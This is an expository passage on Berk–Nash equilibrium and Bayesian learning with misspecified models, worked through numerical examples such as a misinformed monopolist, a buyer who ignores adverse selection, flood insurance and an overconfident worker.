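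| Share of periods at price 10 | Best-fitting line for sales | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 | Preferred price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 − 3 × price | 68 | 100 | 10 |
| 1/100 | 40 − 3.16 × price | 67.4 | 83.9 | 10 |
| 1/36 | 40 − 3.33 × price | 66.7 | 66.7 | Either |
| 1/16 | 40 − 3.5 × price | 66 | 50 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 39 − 3.5 × price | 64 | 40 | 2 |
| 1 | Many lines | 53.6 to 60 | 20 | 2 |

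The monopolist doesn't need to randomise to produce this mixture. A long run of periods at the low price gradually flattens the line it believes in, until the high price looks attractive. Poor sales at the high price then make that line steeper again. These two effects balance at a frequency of 1/36.

Average revenue in equilibrium is (35 × 68 + 20)/36, or about 66.7, so the wrong model costs the monopolist only about 2% of the 68 it could earn. Its beliefs about demand are less accurate than this small loss suggests, especially at the high price, where it expects to sell 6.7 units and the true mean is 2. At the low price, it expects to sell 33.3 units and the true mean is 34.

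Yet it expects to earn 66.7 at either price, and that is what it earns on average. The two figures match because revenue is price times sales, and the condition that determines β makes the errors in predicted sales cancel when each is multiplied by its price and by the share of the time that price is charged. A monopolist that checked only its total revenue would therefore find nothing wrong, although separate accounts for each price would show 68 at one and 20 at the other.

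### A buyer who ignores adverse selection

When sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't, the owners of better goods hold out for more money. A higher offer therefore attracts better goods on average, and a buyer who overlooks this tends to offer too little.

Fudenberg gives a simple numerical version. A good is worth 1, 2 or 3 to its seller, with equal probability, and 2.5 more than that to the buyer. The seller accepts any offer at or above the seller's own value. An offer of 1 gives the buyer an expected profit of 0.83, an offer of 2 gives 1.33, and an offer of 3 gives 1.5, so the best offer is 3.

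In an example from Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter, a buyer knows how often sellers accept each offer but thinks that the quality of the goods has nothing to do with the offer. The buyer sees a good's value only after buying it, so for any offer the buyer keeps making, the best-fitting hypothesis is the true distribution of values among the goods bought at that price.

With Fudenberg's numbers, a buyer who always offers 3 gets every good, at an average value of 4.5 and a profit of 1.5. The buyer expects an offer of 2 to buy goods of the same average value two thirds of the time, for a profit of (2/3) × (4.5 − 2) = 1.67, and so lowers the offer. The best goods are then no longer sold, and the average value drops to 4. The buyer now expects a profit of 1 from offering 1, 1.33 from offering 2, and 1 from offering 3. Staying at 2 is therefore an equilibrium, though the buyer earns about 0.17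 less per period than by offering 3.

Unlike the monopolist, this buyer predicts the results of the current offer perfectly. The buyer's mistake is to believe that an offer of 3 would get more goods of the same quality.

### Several players and private signals

In a game, the two conditions apply to every player at once. Each player has a model class that describes how the outcomes they see depend on their own action. The true distribution of these outcomes also depends on what the other players do, so the best-fitting hypotheses depend on everyone's strategies together.

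Esponda and Pouzo's 2016 definition also lets players receive private signals before they act. A strategy then assigns an action, or a mixture of actions, to each signal. If p(s) is the probability of player i's signal s and σ_i(x | s) is the probability that the player responds to it with action x, the divergence to minimise is

K_i(θ, σ) = Σ p(s) × σ_i(x | s) × K_i(θ; s, x)

where the sum runs over all pairs of signals and actions, and K_i(θ; s, x) is the divergence for one pair, given how the other players behave.

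Even with one player, signals can lead to beliefs that depend on the player's own strategy. One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples comes from a story told by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and watches a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the feedback has no effect. The instructor believes that the second performance equals the first plus some effect of praise or criticism. This belief ignores regression to the mean. Criticising an above-average performance or praising a below-average one harms the instructor's reputation in proportion to the size of the lie.

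The instructor criticises the weaker performances, and better ones usually follow, so the best-fitting hypothesis is that criticism causes the improvement. Suppose the cost is twice the performance's distance from the average. In equilibrium, the instructor then criticises every performance up to about 0.88 standard deviations above average, which is 81% of them. The instructor believes that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 and that praise lowers it by 1.43. With correct beliefs, the instructor would criticise only the below-average half.

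With several players, the definition assumes that no player tries to influence what the others learn. Each player treats the environment as stationary, which is false while the others are still learning but becomes approximately true if their behaviour settles. Esponda and Pouzo's supplement to the 2016 paper adapts the concept to large populations, where one person has a negligible effect on the others. If people see only the results of their own matches, members of the same population can hold different beliefs indefinitely because their experiences differ.

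### How the concept differs from its relatives

Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs, so in the monopolist's one-player problem the only Nash equilibrium is to charge 2 in every period. Berk–Nash and Nash equilibrium coincide if some hypothesis matches the truth exactly and all the best-fitting hypotheses imply the same outcome probabilities for every action, including those the player never takes.

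This can happen even when a player seems to have the wrong theory. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo take from the economist Thomas Sargent, unemployment falls below a natural rate u* only when inflation is higher than the public expected:

unemployment = u* − λ × (inflation − expected inflation) + noise

The government thinks that inflation lowers unemployment whether or not the public expects it, so it fits the line θ₁ − θ₂ × inflation to unemployment. While expected inflation stays at x, setting θ₁ = u* + λx and θ₂ = λ reproduces the truth exactly. The government's model class is therefore correctly specified for any fixed forecast by the public.

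If the government minimizes the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment, it aims for inflation equal to λ times unemployment. The public foresees this, so unemployment stays at u* on average and inflation at λu*. With u* = 5 and λ = 0.5, inflation averages 2.5% and unemployment averages 5%, the same as it would be without inflation. A government that understood the role of surprise, but took the public's forecast as given, would produce the same inflation and unemployment.

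In a **self-confirming equilibrium**, players can be wrong only about things they never observe. Fudenberg illustrates this with an agent who can stay out and get 0, or go in and either win 1 or lose 1. The true chance of winning is 0.6, and the agent considers only 0.1 and 0.6 possible. If it puts 90% probability on 0.1, it expects to lose 0.7 by going in, so it stays out and never finds out that going in would earn 0.2 on average. Staying out is both a self-confirming and a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because it produces no data that could favor either hypothesis, but it is not a Nash equilibrium. The agent's model class contains the truth, so only a lack of evidence keeps the agent from learning it.

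By contrast, the monopolist repeatedly charges both prices, and its predictions are wrong at both. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) uses the smallest divergence to distinguish self-confirming equilibrium from Berk–Nash equilibrium. Self-confirming beliefs must match the feedback exactly, so their divergence is zero. Berk–Nash beliefs need only have the smallest divergence available, and if this is above zero, every hypothesis the agent believes mispredicts the results of some action it takes. If the monopolist's true noise is standard normal, its smallest divergence is about 0.52 per period, which is about the same as the divergence per toss from mistaking a fair coin for one with a 0.9 chance of heads.

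When the model class is correctly specified, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. A self-confirming equilibrium need not be Berk–Nash, however, because the model class may restrict beliefs about untried actions. For example, staying out is self-confirming if any belief about the untried action is permitted, but an agent that allows only for winning chances of 0.6 and 0.7 cannot be pessimistic enough to stay out. The buyer who sees only the goods he or she buys has a misspecified model class, but at an offer of 2 the best model in that class predicts everything the buyer sees, so this Berk–Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming.

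**Cursed equilibrium**, which Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin introduced in 2005, assumes that players make one particular mistake. In its full form, players know how often others take each action but ignore what those actions reveal about the others' private information. Eyster and Rabin meant it to explain the "winner's curse", in which bidders overpay at auctions because they forget that winning means the others thought the prize was worth less.

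Esponda and Pouzo showed that this is the Berk–Nash equilibrium of players who see everything afterwards but are certain that, given their own signal, others' actions are unrelated to the state of the world. Fudenberg's buyer would then see the value of a good even when the seller rejects the offer. The buyer learns that goods are worth 4.5 on average and expects to earn 1.67 from an offer of 2, but earns only 1.33.

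The amount of feedback can change what the buyer offers. Suppose goods are worth 3.25 more to the buyer than to the seller, instead of 2.5. A cursed buyer then offers 3, which is the right offer. For a buyer who sees only purchased goods, offers of 2 and 3 are both Berk–Nash equilibria. A buyer who offers 2 never sees the best goods, and the goods this buyer does see don't seem to justify a higher offer. This buyer earns 1.83 per period, while a buyer who starts at 3 can stay there and earn 2.25.

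Philippe Jehiel's **analogy-based expectation equilibrium** describes players who sort situations into classes and expect others to behave in each situation as they do on average across its class. If all values are in one class, it gives the same offer as cursed equilibrium. If Fudenberg's original buyer instead puts the goods worth 3.5 and 4.5 in one class and those worth 5.5 in another, the buyer recognises that the owners of the best goods ask for more, and offers 3. Esponda and Pouzo proved that this concept, too, is a special case of Berk–Nash equilibrium, with full feedback and a set of models in which actions and states are independent within each class.

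| What the buyer believes (goods worth 2.5 more to the buyer) | Expected profit from offering 1 | From offering 2 | From offering 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth (Nash) | 0.83 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Quality is the same at every offer; sees only goods bought at 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Quality is the same at every offer; sees all goods (cursed) | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Two classes of goods; sees all goods (analogy-based) | 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 3 |

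The older concepts include the bias in the definition of equilibrium. In Esponda and Pouzo's framework, the economist instead specifies what players consider possible and what they observe, and the bias follows from the learning process. This is more demanding, but it shows when a bias will change with the circumstances, as the buyer's bias does when the feedback changes.

### If actions converge, the limit is an equilibrium

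The main justification for the definition is a theorem about learning. If an agent updates by Bayes' rule, always chooses the action that looks best for the current period, and eventually settles on one action a*, then always taking a* is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter sketches the proof for one agent under conditions much like those for Berk's theorem.

The proof starts with beliefs. As in Berk's argument, the average log-likelihood ratio between θ and θ′ decides their posterior odds in the long run. The observations no longer come from a single distribution. But the agent picks each action before it sees the outcome, so once it has chosen a, the expected log ratio for that period is K(θ′, a) − K(θ, a). The deviations from these expected values average out to zero, even though earlier outcomes influence later actions. After many periods the average log ratio is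 therefore close to

K(θ′, σ_t) − K(θ, σ_t)

where σ_t is the set of shares the agent has given to its actions so far. This explains why the definition weights each divergence by the share of its action. If the actions converge to a*, the share of a* goes to one, and the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that fit best at a*. The belief restriction holds.

It remains to show that a* is optimal for some belief that gives probability only to the best-fitting hypotheses. If several hypotheses tie, the posterior may keep moving, but there is always an infinite sequence of dates along which it converges to a limit, μ*, and this limit is such a belief. If there are finitely many actions, the agent takes a* at all sufficiently late dates in the sequence, so a* maximizes expected payoff under the posterior at each of them. Expected payoffs change continuously with beliefs, so a* is also optimal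 at μ*.

The theorem is most useful for ruling things out. Since neither price is an equilibrium for Nyarko's monopolist, its price can never settle down.

There are two versions of the result for mixtures of actions. In the 2016 paper, small random shocks to payoffs make the probability of each action vary smoothly with beliefs, and if these probabilities converge, the limit is an equilibrium of the game with shocks. The other version needs no shocks and is about how often the agent has taken each action. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, showed that these frequencies can converge even when the actions do not. One can read the monopolist's 1/36 as such a limiting frequency.

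A limit of the agent's action frequencies is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if all the best-fitting hypotheses make the same predictions about the actions in use. Esponda and Pouzo call this condition weak identification. Without it, the agent may keep returning to different actions under different beliefs. Each of these actions must then be optimal for some belief that puts all its weight on the best-fitting hypotheses, but no single belief has to justify them all. A limit that meets this weaker requirement is a generalised Berk–Nash equilibrium.

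With weak identification, the theorem also holds for patient agents, who may accept a lower payoff now to learn something useful. If the agent has settled on a* and all its remaining hypotheses make the same predictions about what a* will produce, it learns nothing from taking a*, but it might learn something from another action. A patient agent that still prefers a* must therefore prefer it for the immediate payoff, so a* is also optimal for an agent that ignores the future.

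### What the theorem does not prove

The theorem is conditional and does not guarantee that actions or frequencies converge. It also does not imply that learning can reach every equilibrium. Suppose the agent that watches a fair coin, and considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as possible probabilities of heads, now bets on each toss. Always betting heads is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because the two hypotheses fit the coin equally well and heads is the best bet for an agent certain that the probability is 0.75. But the agent's beliefs never settle, so it will always return to betting tails eventually.

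Esponda and Pouzo proved a limited converse. In a game with small payoff shocks and weak identification, play can converge to any given equilibrium from suitable priors if players are allowed mistakes that vanish over time. The players start out convinced that the equilibrium strategy is right and drop it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. This shows that the equilibrium can sustain itself, but the result relies on that initial conviction to get players there.

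When there are several equilibria, the theorem does not determine which one the agent will reach. That may depend on early luck and on how the agent chooses actions. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. In a case with two actions, each an equilibrium under a different belief, the agent ends up at each with a definite probability.

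## Whether beliefs and actions settle down

An agent can settle at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but nothing so far guarantees that it will. Convergence depends largely on whether taking an action produces evidence that encourages the agent to take it again. Economists have three ways of proving convergence, which track the agent's actions, the share of time it spends on each action, or its beliefs.

### Actions that sustain themselves

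In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) study an agent with finitely many actions and possible outcomes, who may or may not care about the future. They call an action a uniformly strict Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is the only optimal action under *every* belief confined to the hypotheses that best fit the outcomes it produces. An action is an ordinary Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under at least one such belief.

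They prove that these are exactly the uniformly stable actions. An action is uniformly stable if we can make the probability that the agent settles on it as close to one as we like by giving the agent a prior that puts enough weight on hypotheses whose predictions for that action are close to those of the best-fitting hypotheses.

Suppose the action is uniformly strict and the agent starts with such a prior. The agent then expects the action to beat every alternative by more than an experiment would be worth, because it is already confident. It therefore takes the action, and on average the results favour the best-fitting hypotheses. A run of misleading results could still make the agent switch, but this is unlikely if its initial beliefs were concentrated enough. Conversely, if the action is not uniformly strict, some best-fitting hypothesis makes another action at least as good, and an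 agent that starts certain of that hypothesis can take the other action forever.

Fudenberg and colleagues also strengthen the rule that actions can converge only to an equilibrium. If several best-fitting hypotheses make different predictions about an action, the agent's beliefs keep swinging between them while it takes that action. The agent can settle on that action only if it is optimal under each of those hypotheses.

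In one example, a monopolist posts a price of 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 to one customer at a time. Customers' valuations are spread evenly from 3 to 7, but the monopolist thinks they are spread evenly either from 0 to 8 or from 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy. The low range predicts that 3/8 will buy and the high range predicts 5/8, so the two fit equally well. The best price is 4 under the low range and 5 under the high range, and the monopolist switches from 4 to 5 when it comes to think the high range is more likely than the low one.

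Always charging 5 is the only equilibrium in which the price stays the same, but the monopolist cannot settle there. Each sale at 5 multiplies the odds on the high range by 5/3, and each refusal divides them by 5/3. The log odds therefore follow a random walk, which eventually falls below zero, and the monopolist cuts the price to 4. At that price three quarters of customers buy, exactly as the high range implies, so the monopolist goes back to 5. If it cares only about current revenue, it charges 4 less and less often, and the share of periods at 5 tends to one. Esponda and Pouzo note that an action's share can approach 100% even though the agent keeps switching away from it.

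### Following the frequencies instead

Esponda and colleagues deal with such cases by tracking the shares σ_t that the agent has given to its actions after t periods. Each new action changes them slightly:

σ_{t+1} = σ_t + [ 1(a_{t+1}) − σ_t ] / (t + 1)

Here 1(a_{t+1}) is the set of shares that assigns 1 to the action just taken and 0 to every other action. That action depends on the agent's beliefs, but after many periods the beliefs concentrate on hypotheses that fit σ_t nearly as well as possible. The current shares therefore nearly determine how the shares change next.

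The authors approximate this process in continuous time by

dσ/ds ∈ B(σ) − σ

where B(σ) contains every mixture of actions that are each optimal for some belief confined to the hypotheses that best fit σ. This is a differential inclusion, which works like a differential equation but allows several rates of change at once. It needs to, because an indifferent agent may do either of two things. The variable s is a slow clock that advances by 1/t in period t, so it grows like the logarithm of t. Over any fixed stretch of this clock, the agent's actual shares eventually stay as close as one likes to some solution.

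The method requires a finite number of actions, but outcomes can vary continuously. Applying it to Nyarko's monopolist, who charges 2 or 10 and has its only equilibrium at a share of 1/36 for the high price, gives

dσ/ds = 1 − σ if σ < 1/36, and dσ/ds = −σ if σ > 1/36

When the monopolist has charged the high price in less than 1/36 of periods, that price looks better and its share rises, while above 1/36 its share falls. If the monopolist charged 10 in each of the first 100 periods, then, ignoring noise, it would charge 2 until about period 3,600, when the share of the high price would be down to 1/36. If it had instead started with 3,500 periods at the low price, 100 periods at the high price would bring the share up to 1/36.

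Each period counts for only about 1/t of the record, so later switches move the shares less and the swings around 1/36 die out. Every solution comes within any chosen distance of 1/36 by a time that does not depend on where it started, which makes 1/36 globally attracting. Esponda and colleagues proved that the agent's frequencies converge with probability one to a globally attracting equilibrium. The monopolist's average revenue settles even though its price keeps changing.

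Action frequencies can also fail to converge. In one of Esponda and colleagues' examples, an agent with three actions wrongly thinks that its choice has no effect on the outcome. After a long run of one action, another looks best, and the agent cycles through all three. The only equilibrium is to take each action a third of the time, but any small departure from it grows, and the frequencies cycle forever. Each cycle takes the same amount of time on a logarithmic scale, so its actual length is a fixed multiple of the previous one's.

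Such a cycle cannot occur if the hypotheses differ only in a single number between 0 and 1, because the best fit can then only move up or down. Esponda and colleagues proved that beliefs in this case converge with probability one to a hypothesis that supports an equilibrium, as long as there are finitely many such hypotheses and every mixture of actions has a unique best fit that is suitably well behaved.

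### Recovering the martingale argument

Doob's theorem does not apply to a misspecified agent because its beliefs are a martingale only under its own probabilities. Frick, Iijima and Ishii, in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (2023), restore part of the argument with a stricter ranking of hypotheses than KL divergence provides. Say that θ dominates θ′ at action a if, for some power r above zero,

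Σ q(y | a) × [ q_θ′(y | a) / q_θ(y | a) ]^r < 1

The ratio in brackets is the factor by which outcome y multiplies the odds on θ′ over θ. If the inequality holds, these odds raised to the power r fall on average under the *true* probabilities. Doob's argument then applies again, because a quantity that cannot be negative and never rises on average must converge.

The fair coin shows why the power is needed. Of the hypotheses 0.3 and 0.6, 0.6 fits better. A head multiplies the odds on 0.3 over 0.6 by 0.5, and a tail multiplies them by 1.75. The average factor is 1.125, so the average odds on the worse hypothesis rise by 12.5% per toss, even though the odds almost surely go to zero. This happens because rare runs of tails make the odds enormous. Taking the fourth root (r = 1/4) shrinks these extremes, and the average factor drops to about 0.996.

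At any one action, a hypothesis with a strictly smaller KL divergence dominates its rival for some small enough r. But the agent's action changes with its beliefs, so the stability conditions cover all the actions it would take when nearly, but not quite, certain of θ. Certainty about θ is locally stable if a single r lets θ dominate every other hypothesis at all these actions, and unstable if some rival dominates θ at all of them.

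These results allow a continuum of actions, which the other two methods do not in their basic forms. But the main version assumes a finite number of hypotheses, and the agent's choice must vary continuously with its beliefs when the agent is close to certain. If the choice varies continuously everywhere, beliefs also converge globally to the hypotheses that remain after a repeated elimination. Each round eliminates every dominated hypothesis, then works out which actions the agent could still take.

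### Slow learning and a small error

KL divergence gives no guidance if the agent stops producing evidence once it is certain. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo take from this work, a person wants to learn her ability θ, which is either low or high. She chooses an effort a and succeeds with probability aθ + β*, where β* is a base rate unrelated to her. She believes the base rate is β, slightly below β*. She dislikes effort and exerts it only to learn about θ, so she makes some effort whenever she is uncertain and none when she is certain.

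At zero effort, both abilities imply the same chance of success, so being certain of either one is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. To see which one she reaches, suppose her true ability is 0.2, the other possible ability is 0.6, and she believes the base rate is 0.30 when it is actually 0.31.

| Effort | True chance of success | Predicted if ability is 0.2 | Predicted if ability is 0.6 | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
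| 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.330 | 0.320 | 0.360 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.314 | 0.304 | 0.312 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.310 | 0.300 | 0.300 | Tie |

She succeeds one percentage point more often than her base rate allows for, and she can explain the surplus only by ability. At high effort, the surplus is tiny compared with the difference ability makes. But as she becomes convinced of the truth, her effort falls below about 0.05. Below that level, the high-ability hypothesis predicts better, so the evidence moves her beliefs away from the truth. When she is nearly sure of high ability, her effort is just as low, so the evidence continues to support that belief.

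With an error of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the threshold would be about 0.005. Her effort would still eventually fall below it, and she would end up convinced that her ability is 0.6. If she knew the base rate exactly, the true ability would fit better at every positive effort. Frick and colleagues extend the result to more than two levels of ability, where beliefs converge to the highest level from any starting point, whatever the true level is and however small the error.

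Learning from other people is similarly fragile. Esponda and Pouzo report that Frick, Iijima and Ishii had already studied this in 2020, with agents who misjudge how types of people are distributed in the population. Someone who learns from other people's choices has to separate what those people know from what they are like, and even a tiny error about what they are like can prevent correct learning. Takeshi Murooka and Yuichi Yamamoto found comparable fragility among players who misjudge one another's beliefs. Under their assumptions, if there is an arbitrarily small error, there is no chance that a player's beliefs stay close to the truth.

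Because of these failures, a good fit does not show that an agent's beliefs are accurate. An agent whose model is almost right will predict almost perfectly, but its long-run belief about what it wants to know can be as wrong as the model class permits.

### When experiments never end

Patience can also stop an agent's actions from converging. Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack showed in 2017 that a forward-looking agent may keep seeing a benefit from experimenting in cases where a short-sighted agent's actions would converge.

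For example, suppose an agent has two hypotheses and three actions. Action A is best if the agent is confident of the first hypothesis, and B is best if it is confident of the second. A third, safe action produces no evidence and has the highest immediate payoff when the agent is unsure. The results of A favour the second hypothesis, and the results of B favour the first. A short-sighted agent moves from confidence to doubt, takes the safe action, and keeps taking it because it learns nothing more. A sufficiently patient agent never takes the safe action, because it expects a few more trials to settle whether A or B is better. The trials never do, so the agent alternates between A and B indefinitely.

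With a correct model and informative trials, the agent would be right to expect an answer. Here, it keeps sacrificing payoff for information that cannot lead it to a stable conclusion within its model class.

Even without convergence, one can often rule out some long-run behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo introduced Berk–Nash rationalizability in 2025 for this purpose. The procedure starts with a list of all the actions. Each round keeps only the actions that are optimal for some belief confined to the hypotheses that best fit *some* mixture of the actions still on the list. The rounds continue until no more actions drop out. With probability one, every action the agent takes infinitely often is on the final list, so if only one action is left, the agent converges to it.

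The method rules out neither of the monopolist's prices, because sticking to either makes the other look better. It is more informative about the buyer who ignores adverse selection, sees only the goods it buys, and values each good at 2.5 more than the seller does. Goods bought at offers of 1, 2 and 3 are worth 3.5, 4 and 4.5 on average, so any mixture of these offers gives an average between 3.5 and 4.5. An offer of 2 looks best to the buyer whenever it expects an average between 3 and 5. The buyer therefore always ends up offering 2, and the proof does not need to trace how its beliefs change.

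### How much the prior matters

If a single equilibrium attracts every solution, the prior affects only how long the agent takes to get there. The monopolist's share of high prices converges to 1/36, and the buyer's offer to 2, from any prior that gives weight to every part of the model class. Having only one equilibrium does not guarantee convergence. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which the only equilibrium is uniformly strict, yet the agent has no chance of settling on it from some priors.

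A small change in the problem can make the prior matter. When goods are worth 3.25 more to the buyer than to the seller, offers of 2 and 3 are both equilibria. The buyer sees an average of 4.75 when offering 2 and 5.25 when offering 3. Offering 2 is better if the average is below 5, and offering 3 is better if it is above 5, so both equilibria are uniformly strict and therefore stable. A buyer with a strong enough initial belief in good quality will very probably settle at 3, and one with a strong enough initial belief in poor quality will very probably settle at 2.

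In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, we can calculate how much a seller's prior matters. The seller produces 1 or 2 units, and then a competitor also produces 1 or 2. If the seller produces a units and the competitor produces y, the seller earns a × (4.5 − a − y). The competitor sees the seller's choice and produces 2 units with probability 2/3 if the seller produced 1, but only 1/3 if the seller produced 2. The seller thinks the competitor chooses without seeing the seller's output.

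Producing 2 earns 2.33 per period, while producing 1 earns 1.83. But a seller who always produces 1 sees a competitor who usually produces 2, and concludes that it should not produce more. Both choices are uniformly strict equilibria. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that when an agent thinks its actions do not affect outcomes, it has a positive chance of ending at each uniformly strict equilibrium, starting from any prior that covers the model class.

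To get exact probabilities, suppose the seller allows only for chances of 1/3 and 2/3 that the competitor produces 2, and tosses a coin when indifferent. Each time the competitor produces 2, the odds on 2/3 double, and otherwise they halve. When the odds are above even, the seller produces 1, which makes them double with probability 2/3. When they are below even, the seller produces 2, which makes them halve with probability 2/3. The odds therefore tend to move away from even in whichever direction they have started. From odds of 2^k to 1, the chance that they ever return to even is 1/2^k, which gives these results:

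| Prior odds on 2/3 | Chance of ending with the worse output, 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 1/16 |
| 1 to 2 | 1/4 |
| Even | 1/2 |
| 2 to 1 | 3/4 |
| 8 to 1 | 15/16 |

The rest depends on luck, mostly in the early periods. Even infinite later evidence does not correct the result, because the seller's own output determines that evidence.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* finds the same kind of dependence for Thompson sampling, where the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior. When there are two hypotheses, each with a different best action, the outcome depends on which hypothesis each action's results favour. If the results of both actions favour the same hypothesis, the agent converges to that hypothesis from any prior that gives it some weight. If each action's results favour the hypothesis under which that action is best, the agent eventually becomes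 certain of one hypothesis or the other, with probabilities that depend on its initial odds.

Suppose true sales average 10.5 − price, with standard normal noise, and a firm considers two hypotheses for the average, 16 − 2 × price and 12 − 2 × price. The best price is 4 under the first hypothesis and 3 under the second. At a price of 4, the firm sells 6.5 units on average, which is closer to the first hypothesis's prediction of 8 than to the second's prediction of 4. At a price of 3, it sells 7.5 on average, which is closer to the second's prediction of 6 than to the first's prediction of 10. The firm will eventually settle on one price permanently, and if it initially gives the hypotheses even odds, the two prices are equally likely.

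If the firm underestimates how sensitive customers are to price, each price can instead produce sales that favour the hypothesis that didn't recommend it. This happens if true sales average 10.5 − 2 × price and the firm considers 8 − price and 6 − price, which again recommend prices of 4 and 3. The firm's beliefs then fluctuate for ever, but the prior has no lasting influence, because the long-run probability of finding the beliefs in any given range is the same whatever the initial odds.

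The prior matters most where an action provides evidence that the agent can get in no other way. In another of Fudenberg and colleagues' examples, a central bank can let its currency float or peg it to the dollar. A boom is worth 1 with a floating currency and 1.5 with a peg, and a speculative attack, which can happen only with a peg, lowers the payoff by 1. Pegging would earn 1.15 on average, and floating earns 0.5. The bank thinks the chance of an attack under a peg is either 10%, which is correct, or 90%. If it starts out confident enough that the chance is 90%, it always floats, however patient it is, and never gets any evidence about how likely an attack is.

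## Why the best-fitting model can give bad decisions

A misspecified agent's beliefs tend to move towards the hypothesis that fits its data best, but its decisions can get worse even as its predictions improve. Fit is measured by KL divergence, which reflects how well a hypothesis predicts, not how good the resulting actions are. Sometimes acting on the best-fitting hypothesis leads to a bad choice. In other cases it would lead to a good one, but Bayesian updating does not bring the agent's beliefs to that hypothesis.

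### Floods and insurance

Suppose an agent owns a house where each year is dry, wet or a flood year. A flood costs 1,000, and insurance against it costs 1 a year. Going without insurance costs 10 a year on average, so the agent ought to insure. It considers two hypotheses, both false:

| | Dry | Wet | Flood | KL divergence from the truth | Expected flood loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 10 |
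| Low-risk hypothesis | 0.5 | 0.4999 | 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.1 |
| High-risk hypothesis | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.093 | 10 |

The high-risk hypothesis gets the chance of a flood exactly right. It fits worse because its probabilities for dry and wet years are far off, and those years are common but don't affect the decision. The low-risk hypothesis understates the chance of a flood by a factor of 100, but floods are so rare that this adds only 0.01 × log 100, or about 0.046, to its divergence.

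By Berk's theorem, the agent's beliefs converge to the low-risk hypothesis. The agent stops insuring once the odds on that hypothesis pass 10 to 1. If it starts with even odds, this takes about 40 years at the average rate of learning, or about 22 years without a flood. Each flood multiplies the odds on the high-risk hypothesis by 100, which may lead the agent to insure again for a while, but in the long run the evidence from ordinary years outweighs the evidence from floods.

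A frozen-belief agent with the same even odds always estimates the chance of a flood at about 0.5%. It expects to lose about 5 a year without insurance, so it pays 1 a year for insurance for ever, while the updating agent ends up losing 10. The frozen-belief agent does better because its prior was lucky. If it had started with 92% on the low-risk hypothesis, it would never have insured.

The updating agent would also do better with less information. If it recorded only whether there was a flood, the high-risk hypothesis would fit perfectly and the agent would converge to it. Free information cannot lower the expected payoff of an agent whose model and prior are correct, but here the record of dry and wet years leads the agent to the wrong decision.

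A small enough divergence does limit the damage. Take the difference in payoff between the best action and the one the agent chooses, and let R be the width of the range over which this difference varies across outcomes. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that an agent acting on a hypothesis loses at most

R × √(KL / 2)

per period on average. Here R is 1,000, because insurance leaves the agent 1 worse off without a flood and 999 better off with one. The bound for the low-risk hypothesis is about 135 a year, far above the actual loss of 9. To guarantee a loss below 1, the divergence would have to be under 0.000002.

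The best-fitting model can also give bad decisions without rare disasters. *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models* (Massari and Newton, 2020) points out that Bayes' rule may not converge to the hypothesis whose recommended actions earn the most. Their slides on this work describe a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 and a gambler who considers only 0.45 and 0.9. She earns a dollar for each correct call. The KL divergences are about 0.127 for 0.45 and 0.154 for 0.9, so she comes to believe 0.45, bets on tails and wins 30% of the time. If she believed 0.9, she would bet on heads and win 70% of the time. In plain distance, 0.9 is also closer to 0.7, but KL divergence penalises it heavily for giving tails a probability of only 0.1.

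### The overconfident worker

The homeowner and the gambler do not affect their data, but when an agent's actions do, a bad decision can produce evidence that leads to a worse one. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies an agent that is certain its ability is higher than it really is and uses its results to learn about something else.

In one of their examples, a worker's average output is (ability + effort) × return, and the worker wants to learn the return. Suppose that ability and the return are both 1, effort a costs a²/2, and the worker is certain that their ability is 3. The marginal cost of effort is a, so the worker sets effort equal to the return they believe in. At effort a, true output averages 1 + a, and the worker expects (3 + a) × return. The best-fitting return is therefore

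(1 + a) / (3 + a)

Let the worker start with the correct return and keep each level of effort long enough to learn from it:

| Believed return and effort | Output the worker expects | True average output | Best-fitting return | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.43 | 1.38 |
| 0.43 | 1.47 | 1.43 | 0.42 | 1.34 |
| 0.41 (limit) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 1.33 |

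Disappointed by the first results, the worker decides that effort pays less than they thought and cuts back. Output then falls by more than they expected, because the true return is higher than they now believe, and this makes them more pessimistic still. Effort settles where a = (1 + a)/(3 + a), which gives a = √2 − 1. With noise of variance 1, the divergence of the worker's predicted output distribution from the true one has dropped from 2 per period to zero, but the worker earns about 11% less than at the start.

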